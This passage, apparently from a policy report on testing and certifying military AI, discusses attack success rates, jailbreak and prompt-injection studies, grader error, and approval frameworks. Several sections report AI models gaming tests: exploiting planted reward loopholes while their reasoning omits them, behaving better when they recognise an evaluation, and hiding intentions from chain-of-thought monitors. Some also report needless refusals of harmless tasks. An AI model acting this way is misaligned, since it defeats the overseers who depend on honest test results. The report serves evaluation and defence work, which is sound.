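Testers therefore need a threat model in words. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, red-team designers start by describing the system, its vulnerabilities and the people who might exploit them. CSET's examples also list the AI's permissions and the harm that could follow. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, gives the military example of a drone whose language model turns text messages into commands. Its threat model would specify who can send messages,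 which commands the model can issue, and whether a person confirms them. Instead of ε, a requirement could specify how many attempts the attacker gets, how long they take and what the attacker can see of the model's replies.

Frequent updates make the results hard to reuse. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that rapid changes in a system's configuration make it harder for testers to generalise from particular tests. An extreme case occurred while Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) were preparing *Humanity's First Exam*. Google withdrew one of the models they had used and redirected requests for it to a newer one. A unit in that position would, without changing anything itself, be using a model that nobody had tested for its purpose.

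### Success once, and after many attempts

Suppose that an enemy plants messages in radio traffic, hoping that a model will leave a convoy out of its intelligence summary. Testers try 1,000 such messages and 20 work, so the attack success rate per attempt, *p*, is 2%. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that resists 98% of attacks may offer little protection against an enemy who keeps trying. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, for 50 attempts and about 87% for 100.

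The independence assumption can be wrong in either direction. If one convoy in fifty is easy to hide and the rest are impossible to hide, the average success rate is 2% after one attempt and still 2% after fifty. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. Testers should measure success after, say, 1, 10 and 100 attempts for each of the attacker's goals, and use the formula only as a rough check.

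*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition that collected 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts against 22 AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act on a user's behalf. Just over 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.3%, so a supplier could have advertised the result as "97% of attacks blocked". Yet nearly all the agents broke their rules for most of the behaviours tested within 10 to 100 attempts. With *p* at 3.3%, the formula gives 29% after 10 attempts and 97% after 100, so it is a fair guide here.

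Even a model that passes every test may be vulnerable to attack. Browne and Bailey suggest that a model could pass their alignment check, which covers forbidden actions, if extensive testing shows no violation of certain constraints. After 299 random attempts without a success, testers can be 95% confident that *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is below 1%. If *p* is just below 1%, 100 random attempts still have about a 63% chance of at least one success, and an enemy won't choose attempts at random.

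### What happened when attackers adapted

Developers of defences for language models have repeated the errors of those who defended image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence, using gradients, random search, reinforcement learning and human attackers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

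Defences can still make attacks take longer. Britain's AI Security Institute, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. But between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. Hours of skilled work is a useful metric for a defence ministry, which can compare it with an enemy's resources. It is only an estimate, though, because a new technique or an AI attacker could cut those hours sharply.

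An attack score also needs to be paired with a score on ordinary tasks, because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. In Kelly and colleagues' benchmark of harmless tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of runs. These refusals lowered its score for consistent success from 67.4% to 63.0%.

### Right once, or right every time

That benchmark measures whether models get simple questions right repeatedly. It has 136 groups of four closely related prompts, on tasks such as counting the mugs without steam in a photograph. The variants rename things, reorder clauses or change an image's layout while keeping the task the same. Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models. If *c* of the six answers are correct, then

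single-try accuracy = *c* ÷ 6

chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct = C(*c*, 4) ÷ C(6, 4),

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from *c*. With five correct answers, single-try accuracy is 83%. There are 15 ways to draw four answers, and only 5 of them avoid the wrong one, so the chance of four correct answers is 33%. The chance that at least one of the four is correct is 100%. A supplier could truthfully quote any of these three numbers.

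To get the consistent accuracy for a group, Kelly and colleagues multiply the figures for its four prompts. The result is the chance that all 16 answers are correct:

| Model | Single-try accuracy | Consistent accuracy | Consistent accuracy, maths and rule-following | Consistent accuracy, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
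| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 70.8% | 30.5% |

The two GPT models differ by half a point on a single try and by more than five points on consistency. An update to Claude Fable improved its consistency score by 24 points.

These results also show why it is risky to assume that runs are independent. If they were, a model with 97.8% single-try accuracy would get all 16 answers right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 92.4% of the time, because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts that it repeatedly got wrong. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and half from prompts that it sometimes got right. Repeating a question and taking the majority answer could fix some errors on the prompts a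 model sometimes got right, but none on those it always failed.

Different models tend to fail on the same prompts. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three. Michael wants the Pentagon to use several companies' models so that it doesn't depend on one. That is a sensible precaution in case a supplier falls behind or withdraws, but analysts who compare two models' answers will miss the errors that both make.

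Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. The largest causes are misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%), and models repeatedly have trouble with partly hidden objects. A language model needs much the same skills to tell an analyst how many trucks are under the trees. Longer reasoning helps little with visual perception. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistent accuracy rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and rule-following but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. An approval should therefore specify the effort setting, since a unit that lowered it to save computing time could lose much of the accuracy measured in testing.

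Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed while they were writing the benchmark, so the percentages aren't error rates for ordinary work. Individual volunteers, with only pen and paper, correctly answered 90.8% of the original prompts in the final set, which is below the best models' accuracy on a single try. Each volunteer tried a prompt only once, so the study doesn't show whether people are more consistent than models.

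Small error rates matter at military scale. Maven's use peaked at about 20 billion tokens a day during the Iran campaign, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Even at 10,000 tokens per request, that would be 2 million requests a day, and an error rate of 0.1% would produce 2,000 wrong answers.

### Errors in the grading

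Testers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is right or an attack has worked, because people are slow and disagree about borderline cases. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare every answer with a reference. They then had a rival company's model, Claude Fable 5.2, review the answers marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% of them as possibly correct. This suggests that the grader rarely rejected correct answers, but the review could not detect wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

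Agreement between graders also depends on what they judge. Two models that sorted the failures by cause agreed on 84% of them. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models differed more on whether an answer was a near miss, which one found in 40% of cases and the other in 32%. Two graders can also agree because they make the same mistakes, so people still need to check a random sample of passes and failures.

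Grading errors do the most damage when attacks rarely succeed. If *p* is the true success rate, *s* the share of real successes that the grader catches and *m* the share of failed attacks that it marks as successes by mistake, then

measured rate = *sp* + *m*(1 − *p*).

Suppose that *p* is 2%, *s* is 90% and *m* is 3%. The measured rate is then about 4.7%, more than double the true one, and most of the measured successes are false alarms. With a grader that made no false alarms but caught only half of the real successes, the measured rate would be 1%. If the pass mark were 2%, the model would fail with the first grader and pass with the second.

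### Why written reasoning isn't a record

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text reads like an explanation, but it is also output, which the network produces one token at a time through calculations on billions of numbers. It can affect the answer, because the model reads its own words as it writes. But nothing forces the text to include everything that influenced the answer, and training usually rewards a correct or well-liked answer more than an accurate account of how the model reached it. The text can even contradict the answer. Kelly and colleagues' study found 132 failures on simple text procedures, most of them by the smallest models. In 42 of these failures, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

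Researchers measure faithfulness by planting a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a note that an expert favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often its written reasoning mentions the hint.

A defence tester could add a note saying that a senior officer believes a vehicle is military. If the model switches to "military" in 60 cases and its reasoning mentions the note in 15 of them, the disclosure rate is 25%. Some answers change between runs even without the note. If this explains 10 of the 60 switches, and the reasoning mentions the note in none of those 10, the disclosure rate for the other 50 is 30%.

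Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran such tests with six kinds of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%, and the rates were lower on harder questions. The researchers also trained models in settings with a planted loophole that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit it almost every time, but in five of the six settings their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Much stronger models have since replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, so a certifying body would have to repeat the experiment on the version it plans to approve.

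Written reasoning is more informative when a model can't do the task without it. A model can follow a simple hint without mentioning it, but it usually has to work through a long calculation or a complicated plan in writing. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models needed substantial help to hide their intentions on such tasks. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning generally made misbehaviour easier to detect.

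Logging a model's reasoning and searching it for signs of trouble is worthwhile, but treating it as a true account of why the model made a decision is much riskier. If a model ranks a building high on a target list because of one mistaken report, its reasoning may cite three other reports and omit the mistaken one. To find out whether a report mattered, an investigator can remove it, run the same version of the model several times and see whether the ranking changes.

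### When a model recognises a test

A language model may behave differently if something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from records of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing.

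Models can behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained models to avoid covert rule-breaking and cut its rate in one of them from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. The researchers found that increasing this awareness reduced covert behaviour and decreasing it had the opposite effect, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

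A simple calculation shows the possible effect on a test score. Suppose that a model breaks a rule in 1% of cases that it recognises as tests and 10% of all others. If it recognises 80% of the test cases, testers will measure

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

In service, the model might mistake only 5% of cases for tests, and the rate would then be about 9.6%. More test cases of the same kind would make the 2.8% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 9.6%.

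Military tests may be especially easy for models to recognise, since forces often mark exercise messages as such and use invented countries. Testers can replay real message traffic instead, compare test behaviour with logs from service, and report results separately for runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test. Separate reporting is only a partial remedy, because a model's reasoning can leave out that it recognised a test, just as it can leave out a hint that changed its answer.

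### What defence bodies have published

The Pentagon's operational testing manual largely omits generative AI, so most of the official material comes from the CDAO, the department's AI office. Its GenAI Toolkit, announced in *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), takes project leaders through each stage of development. It includes a useful guide for deciding whether generative AI suits a task, along with 33 tools for risks particular to the technology. The toolkit covers what a project should assess but doesn't provide results for any model.

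The CDAO has also run red-teaming exercises, in which people try to make a system fail. In one, more than 200 participants, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, as OrangeSlices AI reports in *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. They produced over 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases. Including clinicians is a strength because they know which errors could hurt a patient. But the success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts. If each finding came from a separate attempt, 800 findings would mean a rate of 10% in 8,000 attempts but 1% in 80,000. Without a rate, the findings are more useful for repairing a system than for deciding whether to approve it.

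Work on repeatable tests is at an earlier stage. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the CDAO hired Scale AI in 2024 for a year to build a test framework and evaluation sets for military tasks, such as organising the findings of after-action reports. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024) tried out common test software on language models and on models that analyse radio signals. It calls for more study of how to balance results across tasks with competing objectives. A model might improve at summarising reports while becoming easier to mislead with planted text, and an average of the two scores would hide the change.

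*Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) gives an initial list of the factors and conditions that matter most when testing military language models, aiming to bring that testing closer to the rigour of other defence testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the CDAO set safety thresholds for procurement, attack models before deployment and keep testing them throughout their use. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply frontier models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them.

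## From measurements to a certification decision

Suppose that an authority will approve a model only if it fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and wants 95% confidence in that. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure would be 0.999^*n*. That chance drops below 5% at

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

Testers therefore need 2,995 random trials without a single failure. If they allow one failure, they need about 4,740.

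This rule often rejects good models. A model that fails once in 2,000 uses meets the requirement but has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. One that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 74% chance. Suppliers will understandably want to retry after a failure, but retries weaken the rule. With ten attempts, a model that fails exactly once in 1,000 uses has about a 40% chance of passing at least once, so the authority has to count every attempt, not just the last.

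The trials also have to be independent. If 2,995 video frames come from 30 flights, and whatever causes an error tends to last a whole flight, the testers have only about 30 independent trials. Thirty flights without an error show only that errors affect fewer than about 9.5% of flights.

### Why the calculation fails against an enemy

The calculation assumes that the cases in service are drawn at random from the same population as the test cases, but an enemy can choose the cases in service. Suppose that a certain roof pattern always fools the invented vehicle classifier, and that one vehicle in a million has it by chance. A test on 2,995 random vehicles has about a 0.3% chance of including one. The classifier passes, and the result is correct for vehicles that nobody has tampered with. But if an enemy finds the pattern and paints it on every truck in a convoy, the classifier will fail on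 all of them.

More random trials won't fix this. Testers could treat each red-team campaign as a trial, but campaigns are expensive, and ten without a success would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 26% of such campaigns succeed. Even that assumes the red teams are a random sample of future opponents, which testers can't draw because nobody has a list of those opponents.

### A pass mark of 40%

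Robust accuracy doesn't depend on which attacks are sampled, because it counts an image only if the label stays the same under every change within the budget. Suppose the authority requires a robust accuracy of at least 40%. Proofs established this stability for 31% of the classifier's 1,000 test images, and 52% survived the known attacks. The classifier's robust accuracy on the test set is therefore between 31% and 52%, which is too wide a range to determine whether it meets the requirement.

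A larger test set wouldn't help much. The sampling error on the 52% is about 3 points either way, and testing 10,000 images would cut it to about 1 point. The gap between 31% and 52% would stay at roughly 21 points, because it comes from images that the verifier couldn't prove robust but the attackers couldn't get the model to misclassify.

The testers have to settle some of the 210 undecided images. Proofs for another 90 would bring the total to 400, or 40% of this set. To be 95% confident that the figure is above 40% for new images of the same kind, they would need about 426 proofs, 116 more than they have now. To show with the same confidence that it is below 40%, they would have to break another 146 images, which would leave at most 374 that could be robust. If the true count lies between 374 and 426, even a verifier that decided every image couldn't settle the question with 1,000 images.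 Only in that case would a larger set be worth the money.

A contract should specify in advance which figure must meet the threshold. The classifier fails at 31% if the supplier must prove robustness, but passes at 52% if the testers must disprove it. The first rule would exclude nearly every accurate model now available, since verifiers can't yet handle most of them. Under the second, a supplier benefits whenever the testers are short of time or skill, so an authority that uses it should at least specify how much effort the testers put into attacking the model.

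### What to do with an undecided result

Refusing approval is the simplest response, but the unit then goes on using its current method, whose risks test reports tend to leave out. If that method is a team of tired analysts who miss more vehicles than the classifier would, refusal may be the more dangerous choice.

Narrowing the permitted use can help, depending on what is narrowed. Excluding snow at dusk, the classifier's worst condition, would raise its ordinary accuracy from 95% to about 97%, and Browne and Bailey's proposal for judging readiness allows this kind of caveat. But an enemy who learns of the restriction can move convoys in snow at dusk, and the restriction doesn't prevent attacks in good weather. Restricting what the label can lead to may be better. If the label only determines which images an analyst looks at first, an error causes a delay but doesn't start a strike.

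Strengthening the tests makes sense when few cases are undecided or the stakes are high. It means buying computing time for the verifier and hiring specialists to attack this particular model. Retraining the classifier to be more robust produces a new model, so the testers have to start again.

Safeguards can make a system acceptable even when the assessment of its model is undecided. Under attack, between 480 and 690 of the model's 1,000 labels could be wrong. If an analyst checks every label, corrects 60% of the wrong ones and leaves the right ones alone, 192 to 276 errors remain, and the system labels 72% to 81% of images correctly. It would meet a system-level threshold of 70% even if the 210 undecided images were never resolved.

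That result assumes that the analyst corrects 60% of errors, a share testers have to measure on attacked images. If the attack also misleads the analyst and that share drops to 40%, the system is right on 59% to 71% of images and the verdict is undecided again. The same problem affects automatic monitors. If a monitor misses 10% of attacks, an analyst misses 10% of the resulting errors, and their failures are unrelated, only 1% get past both. An enemy who searches for images that fool both could raise that figure towards 10%.

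*Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI* (Darling, Hesu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for a drone-detection system. The researchers, at Sandia National Laboratories, found that their model was wrong more often when its uncertainty was high, so high uncertainty could trigger a request for human review. They don't yet know where to set the threshold. A low threshold produces so many alarms that guards may stop responding, and a high one lets drones through.

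### What an audit has to pin down

Much of this trouble starts with requirements that are too vague to test. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) criticises the European Union's AI Act for demanding an "appropriate level" of robustness from high-risk systems without giving metrics or thresholds. The Act exempts systems used solely for military purposes, but the criticism applies to defence as well. A European standard defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", and the TAID Working Group's annex uses the same wording.

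Tamponi and colleagues propose that every robustness requirement specify which kind of performance has to hold up and which changes the system has to withstand. The relevant measure might be precision for a filter that picks safe videos for children, or recall for a shop's theft detector. The changes depend on the system's use, its data and the type of model.

One proposal combines general standards for shared terms, more specific standards for each field, and a repository of tests that providers can add to. Defence would have trouble with the repository, because publishing the best attacks on fielded models would help the enemy. A restricted version shared among allies seems workable, though suppliers would learn less from it.

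Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues published a much longer list in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (October 2026). They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and drew from them 43 requirements in 16 categories. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. About 81% of the 5,504 ratings were favourable, and the practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on external components and supply chains.

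An audit, in their account, goes further than a test. A test produces results under particular conditions, while an auditor judges whether all the evidence is good enough to support a stated claim. The claim has to identify the system, the behaviour expected of it, the conditions and the acceptance criterion. For the classifier, it might read:

*Version 3, on the drone's own processor, labels at least 40% of images from the stated operating domain correctly under every change of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel.*

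An auditor could compare the evidence with that sentence and report that the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim. "The classifier is robust" is too vague to check in this way.

The requirements are a sensible checklist for anyone writing a contract. But the 128 practitioners rated how relevant the requirements are, and Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tried them in real audits. The practitioners' agreement therefore doesn't show that an audit based on the list would catch a bad model.

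### Assurance cases

No single claim is enough to approve a system. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe how a Pentagon programme could build one. Most of them work at the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office.

The case starts from a top-level claim that the system, within its defined scope, will do its job without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in service. The developers break this into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. For the classifier, part of the case might look like this:

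| Claim | Evidence | State of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It labels ordinary images accurately | 950 of 1,000 correct | supported, except for snow at dusk |
| It resists small changes to pixels | between 31% and 52% robust | undecided |
| It resists painted panels and nets | no field trial | unsupported |
| Analysts catch most of its errors | trial on unattacked images only | partly supported |
| The unit will notice unfamiliar conditions | monitor flags 70% of unfamiliar images | depends on the pass mark |

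The table shows clearly that nobody has tested the classifier on painted vehicles, a gap that could easily go unnoticed in a folder of good test reports. Kapusta and colleagues give a similar example in which a security team checks a robot for ordinary software flaws, a safety board checks its mechanical parts, and each approves the part it checked. Neither asks whether an adversarial patch could make the robot move dangerously.

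The process has three phases. Developers prepare by defining the claims and deciding what evidence would support them. They establish assurance by testing, fixing problems and getting the case accepted. They maintain it by monitoring the fielded system and reassessing it. Kapusta and colleagues deliberately leave pass marks, test methods and roles to each organisation, so two programmes could follow every step and still demand very different evidence.

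Courtney (2026), a US Navy lieutenant, reports in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that each service already decides for itself which statistics, sample sizes and attack scenarios are good enough. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers wouldn't have to accept the Air Force's evidence, or even read it. Some retesting would be right because ships' turbines differ from aircraft engines, but ignoring the earlier evidence altogether would be wasteful.

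The person who writes an assurance case usually wants the system approved and can easily make the argument persuasive by choosing favourable evidence. The authority should therefore pay someone else to attack the argument, as a red team attacks the model.

### Risk tiers and readiness levels

Few programmes could afford a full assurance case for every chatbot. Courtney proposes three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Approval |
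|---|---|---|
| 1 | chatbots, document summaries, administration | automated checks within 72 hours |
| 2 | intelligence aids, logistics, predictive maintenance | 15-day review that builds on another service's certification |
| 3 | autonomous weapons, targeting, combat systems | full assurance case with joint authority |

He would also require adversarial testing before any AI model is approved, because a system can currently pass its operational tests and still be easy to attack. He acknowledges that the proposal has no cost estimates.

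Tiers are a good way to allocate limited testing effort if they are assigned by use rather than by product. A language model that summarizes a canteen contract belongs in tier 1, but the same model belongs in tier 3 when its summaries of intelligence reports feed a target list. The vehicle classifier could start in tier 2 as an aid to analysts and move into tier 3 once a commander begins acting on its labels. Someone has to watch for that change in use, because the software won't have changed.

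Browne and Bailey's proposal concerns readiness. The Pentagon has long rated new technology on a scale from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in operations. They point out that an AI model could reach level 7, with a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They would add five gates:

- alignment with the commander's goals and rules
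- confidence justified by tests
- governance, including monitoring and a way to shut the system down
- data suited to the mission
- operators who know how to use the system

A system that had only partly passed one gate could still go into service if the need were urgent and commanders knew about the shortfall. This is realistic about war, though programmes can stretch the meaning of "urgent". The treatment of explanations is weaker, because a system with saliency maps would score better than an equally accurate one without them, even though such maps can be unfaithful and can lead operators to accept more errors. The credit should go to systems whose explanations have helped operators in a trial.

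Darling and colleagues suggest five levels for robustness alone:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | a few scenarios and informal claims |
| 2 | documented tests across known operating conditions |
| 3 | systematic tests that give measured limits on performance |
| 4 | statistical guarantees across the operating domain, with monitoring in service |
| 5 | mathematical proofs that together cover the whole system, with verified safety mechanisms |

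These levels rate the strength of the evidence for a model's robustness, not the robustness itself. A model with a low but proved robust accuracy can therefore rank above an unproved one that is harder to fool, and a buyer who asked only for "level 4 or above" could get a weak model with good documentation. The statistical guarantees at level 4 also assume that future inputs resemble past ones, so they are better suited to natural conditions such as fog than to deliberate attacks.

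### Why one combined score misleads

Officials who have to compare several suppliers will be tempted to average the scores. Take two invented models:

| | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under attack | Wrong labels that operators reject | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 95% | 40% | 75% | 70% |
| Model Q | 99% | 15% | 96% | 70% |

The averages are equal, but an enemy would much rather face model Q. Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because whoever chooses them can decide which model wins. Q wins by 77 to 76 if ordinary accuracy counts double, while P wins by 63 to 56 if accuracy under attack does.

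It is more useful to ask how often the model will meet an attack. Leaving the operators aside, P gets more labels right than Q once attacks affect more than about 14% of vehicles:

4 ÷ (4 + 25) ≈ 0.14,

where 4 is Q's lead in points without an attack and 25 is P's lead under attack. A commander can have an opinion about whether the enemy will tamper with one vehicle in seven. Nobody can have a sensible opinion about whether robustness deserves a weight of 0.25 or 0.5. The enemy also has a say, since attacks will become more common if the force chooses Q.

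Owotogbe and colleagues list other properties that can suffer when developers improve robustness, including efficiency, explainability, privacy and cost. For example, a model that withstands attacks but takes ten seconds per image may be useless on a drone. Darling and colleagues want certifying bodies to set out such trade-offs explicitly, although how to do so mathematically remains an open problem. A reasonable start is to set a minimum for each property, reject any model that misses one, and show the remaining models' scores side by side.

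### When a metric becomes a target

Once a contract depends on a score, developers will optimize for it. If the contract names a particular attack and a budget of 8 brightness levels, for example, they can train the classifier against exactly that attack and budget. Its score will rise, and some of the improvement may be real, but the classifier could still fail at 12 levels or when a net covers a truck. Testers can make this harder by keeping some attacks and budgets secret and changing them between evaluations. Suppliers will object that they can't meet a requirement they haven't seen, but the authority can publish the threat model and withhold only the individual tests.

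Buyers respond to targets too. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) orders metrics for how quickly its priority projects deploy AI and how much people use the systems. The department will decide which systems get more money and which to drop mainly on the basis of usage and mission impact. Usage is easy to count, and an unpopular tool is often a bad one. But people can use a model heavily because it is fast and fluent, or because doing so raises their commander's usage figures. If the department also counted errors found in service, it would be much harder for a popular but unreliable model to score well.

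### What an update invalidates

*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between platforms that armed forces buy over decades and AI models that may need to change within hours. It calls for incremental certification, in which an authority re-examines what changed and keeps the rest of its earlier approval. It also calls for a demonstration of this approach between 2027 and 2029, along with an open robustness benchmark.

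Incremental certification works well for ordinary software, where an engineer can often show that a change to the map display doesn't touch the brakes. Retraining a neural network can alter every parameter, so no part of the model is safely unchanged. The parts around the model are a better candidate:

| What changed | Evidence that still holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | tests of unchanged software and sensors | accuracy, attacks, proofs, explanation checks; operator trials if the errors differ |
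| The processor or number format | most evidence about data and training | comparison of outputs, speed, any proof with a thin margin |
| The region or season | proofs about individual images | accuracy by condition, coverage, the monitor's false alarms |
| The enemy's methods | sound proofs, within their budget | attack tests and field trials |
| The screen or the operators | tests of the model alone | operator trials |

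Kapusta and colleagues propose that developers reassess a system at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever someone identifies a new risk. Regular reassessment matters because the enemy can change without warning.

A total score is a poor check on an update because it can hide new errors. Suppose the old and new versions of the classifier both label 950 images correctly, but the new one fixes 30 old errors and makes 30 new ones, all on trucks under tarpaulins. Operators who had learned where the old version failed would not know to watch for the new errors. Testers should therefore compare the versions image by image.

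A programme that updates its model every month and repeats the 1-in-1,000 test each time needs nearly 36,000 fresh trials a year. A language model that answers questions with known answers can complete these in an evening. If the trials need aircraft, suitable weather and crews, running that many is not feasible, and the programme has to update less often, accept a weaker guarantee or rely on simulation.

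### Who does the measuring

Suppliers want to sell a system and programme offices usually want to field it, so American law has an independent office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversee operational tests. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons whose testing had missed serious faults.

In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the office to cut its staff and drop every function that the law didn't require. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order and 30 after it, according to a letter from members of Congress published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The number had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The programme that assesses cybersecurity was back to 9 of its 10 posts, while the office for land warfare had 5 of its original 19.

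The office also oversees fewer programmes, 173 in 2025 compared with 265 the year before. Some of those no longer on its list had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026). Staff told GAO that they each had more programmes, some in fields they didn't know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They named electronic warfare as one gap in expertise, which is worrying for AI because an enemy would use jamming and deception to attack a model's sensors. Scanlon (2026) also reports that only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's fast-track purchasing route were on the office's list in February 2026.

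GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some of the office's work. It identified a risk from the cuts but did not identify any weapon that had failed because of them. But if fewer people are looking for faults, a lack of reported faults is weak evidence that there are none.

Outsiders also have less information now. Senator Warren's office objected in its letter that the testing office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon defends the cuts to the office as a saving, while critics warn of costly mistakes. In the order, the secretary estimated the saving at more than $300 million a year. Secrecy is reasonable for some results, because an enemy could use a list of attacks that work, but these reports had already left out classified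 findings, and the law requires an unclassified version.

The Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI has filled only three of its ten posts. In February 2026 the Pentagon had 378 reported uses of AI, according to GAO's October report. The military services and agencies do most of the practical work, but the office has to coordinate it, and that has gone badly. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog's account of the GAO findings, reports that the coordinating council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and has no charter. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. The Pentagon has accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staffing needs.

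Independence is also a concern, because one official oversees both the office that sets the Pentagon's AI policy and a board that can waive parts of it. The Pentagon placed its AI office under the head of research and engineering in August 2025. The January strategy puts the same official in charge of a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any requirement that isn't in law. The strategy lists certification and test and evaluation among the areas where blockers should be removed.

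### Thirty days to deploy

The strategy also requires the AI office to make it possible to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Courtney reports that the services routinely take three to six months just to authorise software for their networks. This authorisation is mainly a security check and provides little evidence of how well a model performs.

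The Pentagon argues that military AI is a race, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In its view, operators should try new tools early, report problems within days and get fixes before the enemy adapts. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treats barriers in testing as operational risks (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

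Keeping an old model in use is also a decision, but no one requires it to pass a test. One recent update to Claude Fable raised its score for consistently correct answers by 24 points, so a unit that waited six months for approval would have used a markedly less reliable model during that time. Some faults also appear only when real operators use a system, no matter how long testing lasts.

Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers had to be removed, but object that the Pentagon hasn't built the capacity to evaluate what it now deploys. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 repeated the one-month target and made assurance one of its four pillars, but assigned it no office or funding. Kane and Chaudhry argue that haste can also slow adoption, because operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has worked out how it fails, and then work around it. The department also missed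 its July deadline for showing that its priority projects worked.

The critics' argument is stronger than the Pentagon's for models that help choose targets, but weaker for most office work. Thirty days is plenty of time to run automated benchmarks and a library of known attacks, but very little for specialists to design an attack on a new model or for a unit to run a trial with its own operators. An authority could put a new model on office computers within the month and withhold it from targeting until the slower tests are finished, but the strategy sets the same deadline for both uses.
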